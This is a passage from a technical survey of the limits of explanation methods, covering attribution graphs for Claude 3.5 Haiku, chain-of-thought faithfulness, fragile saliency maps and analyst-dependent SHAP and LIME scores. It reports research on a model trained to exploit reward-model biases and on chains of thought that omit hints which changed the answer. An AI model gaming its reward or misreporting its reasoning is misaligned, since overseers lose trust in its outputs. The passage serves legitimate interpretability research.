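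Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the answer comes partly from a shortcut.

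### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the replacement model misses. Without error nodes, the largest version for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text may be higher, because they tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for that model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku transcoder had 30 million features.

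Two further scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. Suppose the prompt leads to the output through a chain of five links, and 10 percent of the input at each link comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. A graph can therefore be nearly complete at every node and still leave about two-fifths of the influence on the output unexplained.

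The scores reported in 2026 follow this pattern. For its own transcoder design, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages over 100 prompts of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, with slightly lower values for two alternatives. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both sets of figures come from the tools' developers, and the models and prompts differ, so the figures do not show a trend. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), which released a version of its tools for openly available models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

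A high score also doesn't mean that people can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's original neurons would leave nothing out and have a replacement score of 1.0, but nobody could read it. With 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope family of transcoders scored higher than ordinary neurons on 30 random prompts, but another type of transcoder did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found a clear advantage for transcoders, so the benefit seems to depend on how developers train them.

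Making a graph readable also reduces its coverage. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a 27-node version scored 0.58. The published diagrams are even simpler, because the researchers then group related features by hand and leave out those they consider obvious.

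### What the scores do not count

Neither score penalises a graph for ignoring how attention patterns arise, because the method takes those patterns as given. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain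 attention patterns through the features that interact to produce them.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can decide the outcome. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in its role as an assistant, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know what switched the "can't answer" features off. To find this mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues had to suspect that something was missing from the graphs, then compare prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

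Even a feature that appears in the graph may have the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Many features seem to mean "say 'during'", but none was active on all twelve prompts, so each must represent something narrower than its label.

The opposite can happen too. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. In ordinary training text, one feature was active almost exclusively in passages about a fictional study of those biases. But it was also active in all of a set of 100 short conversations with the assistant, whatever their subject, and in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. A researcher who started with the conversations could easily have labelled the feature "talking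 to an assistant", so the label depends on which texts the researcher reads, as it did with BERT's neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the bias information had become part of the model's assistant character. They based this on an experiment as well as on the label. The model tended to follow a requested poem with a verse about the poem itself, and when they suppressed the bias features, the probability of that extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent.

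### Checking an account by intervention

That experiment illustrates the main defence of partial accounts, which is that researchers can use a description of one component to predict what changing it will do, then test the prediction without understanding the rest of the model. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". This shows that the state features influenced the answer to this prompt in the direction expected from the graph, whereas a reader of BERT's top sentences has no comparable evidence.

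Suppressing features can change a model's answer even when those features were not the main influence on it. The model trained to exploit reward-model biases recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, one of the biases it had learned. In the graph, the bias features supported "chocolate" only weakly, while features active in recipes in general supported it more strongly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An analyst who saw only this test might conclude that the model recommends chocolate because of the bias features, and miss the larger contribution of the recipe features.

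Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions also results from the method itself. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations before a chosen layer at fixed values during an intervention, which guarantees that effects on features up to that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter several features at once, try different layers and use the one with the largest effect. Across pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after an intervention, the direction of the change was similar in the replacement and original models (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

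An intervention can create the effect it is meant to reveal. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a model's activity along a chosen direction may work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose one internal number, $c$, varies with the topic of a text but has no effect on the output, while another, $d$, controls the output but is always zero on the texts under study. Text 1 has $(c,d)=(1,0)$ and text 2 has $(-1,0)$. An analyst suspects that the sum $c+d$ represents the topic and copies its value from text 2 into text 1. The smallest change that does this subtracts 1 from both numbers, giving $(0,-1)$. The output changes because $d$ is no longer zero. The analyst concludes that the model uses the topic, although the output never depended on it on real texts.

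In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the proposed test can reject accounts that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. The two groups disagree about how often real interventions work in this way and whether an account that fails the test is therefore wrong, but not about the arithmetic of the example.

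### The reasons a model states

A language model can also produce an explanation in words. Many recent models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This is a different kind of partial account, because the model generates these steps the same way it generates any other text, and nothing requires the steps to describe the computation behind the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's own explanation of how it did a simple sum with a graph of its internal computation. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph instead showed two parallel paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other using the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. The researchers suggest that the model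 learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons without looking inside it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint evidently influenced those answers, they count how often the stated reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a version of this test, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the explanations almost never mentioned them, giving other reasons for the wrong answers.

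Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same design to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. These rates are higher than in the earlier experiments, though the hints and questions differ. Most explanations still left out the hint that had changed the answer.

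The test detects only the omission of influences that the researchers planted, and gives no direct estimate for influences that nobody thought to vary. A chain of thought that mentions the hint may still omit something else. For the planted influences, however, the evidence is strong, because comparing the two versions of the question does not require anyone to interpret a feature.

Attribution graphs can sometimes show how a hint affects a model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem in which it had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, but the true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely,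 and when the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation consistently arrived at those. On a problem that required the square root of 64, however, the model computed 8 whatever answer they suggested.

The graph did not show why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the problem was artificial and that they knew what they were looking for. An auditor who did not already suspect something would have a harder task.

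### Language models trained to be explained

Madsen and colleagues argue that all these methods share a weakness because ordinary training does nothing to make an explanation valid. In 2026 they proposed that developers decide in advance which explanations a model must support, then train it to support them. Guide Labs' own Steerling-8B demonstrates this approach.

Their recipe starts with the training data. Software labels more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from Steerling-8B's library, and the model learns to represent them. A layer near the end of the network then makes the score of each possible next token an exact sum:

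$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y).$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for token $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. If "medicine" contributes 2.5 to a score of 6.0, removing that contribution at this layer lowers the score to exactly 3.5. With a sparse autoencoder, such an exact change is not guaranteed, because its features are not part of the original calculation.

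Steerling-8B's training also addresses the problem of off-distribution inputs, which LIME and SHAP create. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a normal input for it. The user can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by hiding it and observing how the output changes. A third kind of explanation retrieves training texts that the model represents similarly to its output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this similarity does not show that those texts caused the output.

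Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an explanation of this kind. The first three concern cause and effect. The quantities the explanation refers to must take part in the computation, the explanation must correctly predict the effect of an intervention, and training must have prepared the model for that intervention. In addition, the human-readable description of each concept must be accurate, and the concepts together must account for a large enough share of the prediction. The explanation must also report the remainder.

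The exact sum satisfies the condition about predicting interventions on concepts, but it does not ensure that the concepts are described accurately. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The figure for its contribution would be correct, but the label would still mislead a user checking for the influence of gender. They also say that their guarantee covers specified questions and does not make the whole model understandable. A conventional network before the concept layer determines how active each concept is. For the question about Dallas, the sum might show that "Texas" contributed to "Austin", but a user who wanted to know how the model got from Dallas to Texas would again need a post-hoc method to explain that network.

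## Image heat maps that change while the prediction stays the same

A heat map covers the whole image but can still be unreliable. A change to the image too small to see can move the map's bright areas while the network's prediction stays the same. A doctor using the map of a pathology slide to decide where to take a biopsy might then choose a different spot, with no sign that anything was wrong.

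### Changing the map but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter its heat map but not the prediction. They used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified all 512 correctly. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. They drew the maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces the score back through the network by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. In the main results, no colour value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a difference people do not notice.

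Two measures compared the maps before and after. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps rank all the pixels, and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Top-1000 overlap is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that are still among the highest 1,000 afterwards.

Randomly moving every value up or down by 8 reduced the average overlap to less than 30 percent for all three methods. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 2 percent in an image of about 50,000 pixels, so the maps still had much in common. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, although small patches were sensitive. Random noise would therefore rarely mislead someone about which object mattered, but it could easily mislead them about individual pixels.

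To change the maps deliberately, an algorithm altered each image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most. From the resulting images that kept the original label, it chose the one whose map had changed most. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both reduced the overlap and rank correlation between the original and new maps much more than random noise did, while the network's confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disrupt, and CIFAR-10 maps changed less than ImageNet maps.

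A third version pushed the bright area towards a chosen region. In a photograph that the network classified as a trailer truck, the bright area moved to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues give no average for this version because each image needs its own target. Their examples therefore show that it can work, but not how often.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, provide better evidence on that point. They altered one image until its map matched that of an unrelated image, by minimising

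$$\lVert h(x')-h^{t}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $h$ the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises a change in the output. They ran the search on 100 images for each of six methods, using the VGG-16 network. The new maps closely resembled their targets, no classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

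These searches took hundreds or thousands of steps and needed access to the network's gradients, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce the same effect. The random test is a better guide to the effect of accidental changes, while the deliberate searches matter where somebody gains from misleading the reader. Baniecki and Biecek note that later attacks don't need access to the model.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring training examples instead of pixels. Each score estimates how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more or less. The researchers trained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers and examined 200 test images. When they deliberately changed each pixel value by at most 8, only two of the five most influential training images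 stayed in the top five on average, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower. Random changes of about 10 per pixel value lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

### How a small change turns the gradient

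Even a function of two features, such as $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, shows the effect. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and depends only on the first feature, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 has shifted all the attribution from the first feature to the second.

The gradient jumps because this function has a sharp corner where the two features are equal. If the corner is slightly rounded, the gradient turns quickly but smoothly, and second derivatives describe how fast. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

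$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $H$ gives the rate at which one feature's gradient changes as another feature changes. One way to round the corner is

$$f_\beta(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta(x_1-x_2)}\big),$$

which approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta=100$, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is (0.73, 0.27), and the entries of $H$ are 19.7 on the diagonal and −19.7 off it. Moving to (0.99, 1.00) should therefore change the first feature's gradient by about $19.7\times(-0.01)-19.7\times 0.01=-0.39$. The true change is −0.46, to 0.27. The output is 1.003 at both points.

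Images have many more features, so an attacker can change more inputs at once. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a one-layer model $S=g(w^Tx)$, in which a change $\delta$ alters every entry of the gradient by the same proportion, roughly $w^T\delta\,g''/g'$. If all $n$ weights have equal size and $w$ has length 1, changing each input by $\epsilon$ with the most damaging signs gives $w^T\delta=\epsilon\sqrt n$, whereas random signs typically give about $\epsilon$. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so the deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective as a random one, compared with 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. This is consistent with both the weak effect of random noise and the better results on small pictures.

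The one-layer model explains the size of the effect but not why the bright areas move. In that model, every score changes in the same proportion, so the bright areas stay in place, and the direction that changes the map most also changes the output most. In deeper networks the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be perpendicular, which lets an attacker change the map without changing the prediction.

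Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient points straight out of it. For the maximum function, the inputs with output 1.00 form a right-angled corner, so a short step around it turns the gradient by 90 degrees. Many image networks use the ReLU function, which produces flat pieces that meet at kinks of this kind. If each ReLU is replaced with softplus, a rounded version whose sharpness is again $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues can prove a limit:

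$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The distance $d$ is measured along the surface, so it can be long even when two images are almost identical pixel by pixel. The inequality is an upper bound, so high curvature allows a large change in the map but does not guarantee one.

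### Is the method or the network at fault?

In the example of the maximum, both gradients are correct. A small increase in the second feature has no effect on the output at (1.00, 0.99), but it does at (0.99, 1.00). Someone could therefore object that a map should change when the model's local behaviour changes, and that an unchanged map would be wrong at one of the two points.

Ghorbani and colleagues agree. They write that vulnerable maps do not imply broken methods, since each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, and they attribute the difference between maps to the fragility of the network. The gradient is therefore computed correctly, but that does not help the doctor. She wants to know which part of the slide led to the diagnosis, and sensitivity to tiny changes is a poor answer if it differs between two slides that she cannot tell apart.

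Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, removed the network's behaviour as an explanation. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift:

$$w^T(x+m)+\big(b-w^Tm\big)=w^Tx+b .$$

Here $b$ is the original constant and $m$ is the shift. Both networks reach 98.3 percent accuracy, and they have the same output and gradient for every digit, so their plain gradient maps were identical. Three other methods gave different maps for the two networks: gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the layers.

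Suppose a single white pixel has weight 2 and the output is 2. In the original coding, gradient times input gives the pixel a credit of 2 × 1 = 2. In the shifted coding white is 0, so the credit is 2 × 0 = 0, although the output is still 2. The credit for a black pixel with the same weight goes from 0 to −2.

Kindermans and colleagues also added the same pattern, computed from a drawing of a cat, to every image, and again cancelled it inside the network. The digit remained visible, but the maps from several methods showed a cat. Integrated gradients with a black baseline image had passed the simpler test, because the baseline shifted with the other images, but it failed this one. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, passed both tests.

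The objection about local behaviour does not apply here, because that behaviour is the same in both networks. Integrated gradients can be defended differently, because a baseline of zero means a black image in one coding and a white image in the other. The two maps therefore compare the input with different images, and both may be right. The mistake would then be treating zero as a neutral choice. Normalising the data beforehand would undo this particular shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it would not protect against every transformation.

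### Averaging and smoothing

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their maps. One of the main reasons for averaging, according to Sarpong and Commey, is that raw gradient maps lack Lipschitz stability, a limit on how much a map can change per unit of change in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. Each copy requires its own pass through the network, so the map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

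Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, an alternative that takes less computation because it needs only a single pass. It replaces each ReLU with softplus when computing the map, while the original network still makes the prediction. Lowering $\beta$ to around 1 recovered the original map from manipulated images for all six methods. When the attack targeted the smoothed map itself, maps from β-smoothing and SmoothGrad were about equally resistant, and much more resistant than unsmoothed maps. Dombrowski and colleagues also proved that, for a one-layer network, averaging over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the β-smoothed gradient.

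Both repairs can be calculated for the maximum function. In the table, SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

| Method | Credit at (1.00, 0.99) | Credit at (0.99, 1.00) | Credit at (1.00, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| β-smoothing, β = 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.00 |
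| β-smoothing, β = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.31 |

Near the corner, splitting the credit is arguably better than giving it all to one feature. At (1.00, 0.20), however, with β = 1 the second feature gets 0.31 of the credit, even though it would have to rise by 0.80 before it affected the output. The smoothed map describes a related but different function, whose output at (1.00, 0.99) is 1.69 rather than 1.00. Averaging over stronger noise would have a similar effect. Neither repair fixes the problem of shifted inputs, since Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad has the same fault as whatever method it averages.

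Recent tests confirm that a method with more stable maps can do worse on other measures. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six methods on six image networks. To measure stability, they made 50 random alterations to each of 100 images and recorded the largest change in the map. SmoothGrad's figure was 5 to 17 times lower than that of integrated gradients. But SmoothGrad also had the lowest insertion score on every network. This score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as an image's pixels are revealed in order of their attribution. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 and integrated gradients 0.40. The comparison did not include the plain gradient, so it does not isolate the effect of SmoothGrad's averaging.

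Myana and colleagues' own method changes how integrated gradients weights each step of its path. A feature's weight depends on its squared gradient divided by a parameter called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the weights more equal. The method runs at most about 25 percent slower per step than integrated gradients. They report that it is about 55 times as stable as the next-best method, averaged over the six networks and three stability measures. Two of those measures use the absolute change in the scores, so a method that produces smaller scores looks more stable. On the third, which adjusts for the size of the scores, the lead ranges from 1.4 to 13 times. On the fidelity measures, including the insertion score, the method's lead over the strongest competitor averaged only 0.44 percent.

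### Training for stable gradients

If the network is at fault, an obvious remedy is to train a better one. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when somebody alters the image, and it often produces cleaner gradient maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, obtained a similar result by penalising large gradients. For a training loss $\mathcal L$, they minimised the average of

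$$\mathcal L+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert^2 .$$

On ImageNet, networks that better resisted attacks on their predictions also had maps that aligned more closely with the image. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability. On handwritten digits, for example, marking an empty area as important adds nothing to a map's alignment score, even though a missing stroke may distinguish one digit from another.

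Adversarial training, which protects a model's predictions, does little for its heat maps. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the maps of two classifiers of digits and measured how much of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 58.5 percent with adversarial training and 57.3 percent without it. The geometry would suggest this result, since an attacker can change the input along a surface where the output stays constant. Training that targeted the maps directly raised the overlap above 80 percent.

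*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. For a one-layer model, it traces the instability of the gradient to the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights, which is consistent with Dombrowski and colleagues' bound. All such methods require retraining, so they cannot help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Etmann and colleagues noted in 2019 that every known defence against attacks on predictions lowered the classifier's accuracy.

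### Certified bounds

Surviving known attacks does not rule out a better one, so some researchers look for a guarantee. Levine and colleagues modified SmoothGrad so that each noisy copy marks its highest-scoring pixels with 1 and the rest with 0. A pixel's final score $\bar h$ is the share of copies in which it was marked. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker's total change is at most $\rho$, pixel $i$ is certain to stay at or above pixel $j$ whenever

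$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge\bar h_j ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma$ is ten times $\rho$. A pixel with a score of 0.90 then stays ahead of every pixel that now scores 0.86 or less. Counting such pairs gives a minimum overlap between the original map and any attacked one.

The formula assumes an infinite number of copies. With 50 copies, the allowance for sampling error is so large that two pixels need scores at least 0.79 apart, which makes the guarantee useless. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.86 to 0.79. Even then, the bounds were unsatisfactory for ordinary SmoothGrad and useful only for the version with marked pixels.

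The guarantee also covers only very small changes. In Levine and colleagues' ImageNet results, $\rho$ is 0.03, where $\rho$ is the square root of the summed squared changes and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value of one pixel by about 8 levels out of 255 would reach that limit. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed a change of 8 levels in every colour value, which gives a $\rho$ of about 12, or 400 times as much. Levine and colleagues consider their bound loose, and a slightly relaxed version of their method withstood larger attacks on CIFAR-10 clearly better than SmoothGrad. However, it did no better than an existing SmoothGrad variant that averages squared gradients and has no useful guarantee.

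*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes the guarantee easier to use. It treats the map as a segmentation, giving every pixel a label, and certifies each pixel separately. A user can then see which parts of the map are certified, which an overlap figure for the whole image doesn't show. This method also estimates its guarantee from many noisy copies of the image.

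### Combining methods

An attack on one explanation method may leave others largely unaffected. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which an attacker made one kind of map imitate a target, while the average of three alternative methods changed much less. Averaging requires one computation for each method. An attacker who knows which methods are combined could target the average, so the example only supports averaging as a defense against an attack on a single method. Averaging also combines maps that measure different things, such as sensitivity to small changes and contribution relative to a black image. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair explanation methods or models.

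### Stable maps that mislead

A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but contains no information about the model. Myana and colleagues' method gets close to producing such a map at high temperatures, where the weights become uniform, so they chose an intermediate temperature. They warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee faithfulness. A map can also be stable because it mostly traces the outlines of the image, as maps from some methods do even when the network's weights are random.

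Smoothing may remove information about the model along with the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the noise in gradient maps reflects features the network has learned or a limitation of the method. If the network responds to fine, irregular patterns, a smoothed map hides them. Viewers would probably prefer the smoothed map, so it would be more plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense but less faithful.

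Heat maps can also differ between models that make the same predictions, even when each model's gradient is exact and never changes. Real images lie on a surface that occupies only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function's values on such a surface do not constrain its slopes in directions leading off it. Suppose two features are always equal in real data. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=101x_1-100x_2$ then give the same output on every real case, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first model and (101, −100) for the second, at every input. Both maps are stable, but the second shows two huge opposing effects that cancel exactly on all real data.

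## SHAP and LIME scores that depend on the analyst's settings

SHAP and LIME scores can change even when the model, the person and the prediction stay the same. Before running either method, an analyst has to decide how to record each feature, which other people to compare the person with, and how to treat features that vary together. The software has defaults for most of these decisions, so an analyst can make them without noticing. A reader who sees only the chart can't tell which settings the analyst used.

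### Age bands and race categories

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested two ordinary decisions: how to group ages and how to group race categories. They used two sets of 2018 American Community Survey records from Virginia. With XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, they predicted who earned more than $50,000 in the first set (46,144 people) and who had public health insurance in the second (25,524 people).

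In one series of tests, the researchers replaced exact ages with bands, trained a new model on the result and computed SHAP scores. In the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. (Those data have only eight features, so the ranking presumably counts each yes-or-no column that the researchers made from features such as occupation.) Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. Age generally looked less important with fewer bands.

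Race originally had four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other). Merging these into two, one category and everyone else, lowered the average SHAP score for race regardless of which category was kept separate. When the two categories were Asian and everyone else, race was the top feature for far fewer people than with the original four, but its average score among those people was higher. Race can therefore have a low average score even when it counts heavily for a few people.

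Some of these changes may be accurate, because the models also changed. A model given only "Asian" or "not Asian" cannot use that column to treat Black and white people differently, but it may still do so through other features that correlate with race.

That defence does not apply to a second series of tests, in which Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. In the income data, they grouped ages into twelve bands and replaced each exact age with the median of its band. For one person, age then fell from first to fifth in importance. In the insurance data, putting Black and white people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

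An analyst can change a SHAP score by grouping a feature's values into bands. Suppose a bank's model outputs each applicant's age divided by 100, and the bank approves applicants whose output is at least 0.5. The four applicants are aged 20, 40, 40 and 60. With only one feature, the SHAP score is the applicant's output minus the average output, so the 20-year-old gets 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The analyst then replaces each age with the median of its band, "under 50" or "50 and over". The 20-year-old is now treated as a 40-year-old, the average output rises to 0.45, and the SHAP score shrinks to −0.05. That score is correct for a 40-year-old applicant, but not for the 20-year-old the bank refused.

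Checking the decision would not reveal the substitution, because 0.20 and 0.40 both lead to a refusal. Hwang and colleagues measure fidelity this way, as the share of people whose SHAP scores add up to the original decision, and it was at least 98 percent for all the race groupings they report. A lender could exploit the effect on purpose. A computer search for favourable age bands pushed age down the rankings while fidelity stayed at 88 percent or more.

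### LIME's random sample and neighbourhood

LIME's scores can also depend on chance, because with many features it has to rely on a random selection of altered inputs. In the earlier loan example, it could use all four versions of the application, and its coefficients were −0.42 for income and −0.24 for debt. If a random selection had left out the version with only income changed, both coefficients would have been −0.30, so the two features would have appeared equally important. If it had left out the version with only debt changed, they would have been −0.48 and −0.12, and income would have appeared four times as important as debt.

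*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it relies on randomly generated records, and *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this random draw as the main source of the instability. One proposed repair uses actual training records instead. The explanation is then repeatable, but it may describe the model badly where there are few records. Fixing the random seed also makes the explanation repeatable, but no more accurate. A larger sample reduces the error but requires more computation.

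The analyst also chooses LIME's width setting, which determines how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Take the model $f(x)=x^3-x$ at $x=0$. A straight line fitted to the outputs at $-w$, 0 and $w$ has slope $w^2-1$. With $w=0.5$ the slope is −0.75, so the feature appears to lower the output, but with $w=2$ the slope is +3, so the feature appears to raise it. Each line describes the model correctly over its own range.

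A narrow neighbourhood also makes explanations less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a limit on how fast an explanation can change as the input moves, for SmoothGrad and for a version of LIME for continuous features:

$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}.$$

Here $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. Halving the width doubles the limit on the rate of change. A wider neighbourhood lowers this limit but averages over cases that may have little to do with the applicant.

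### SHAP's background data

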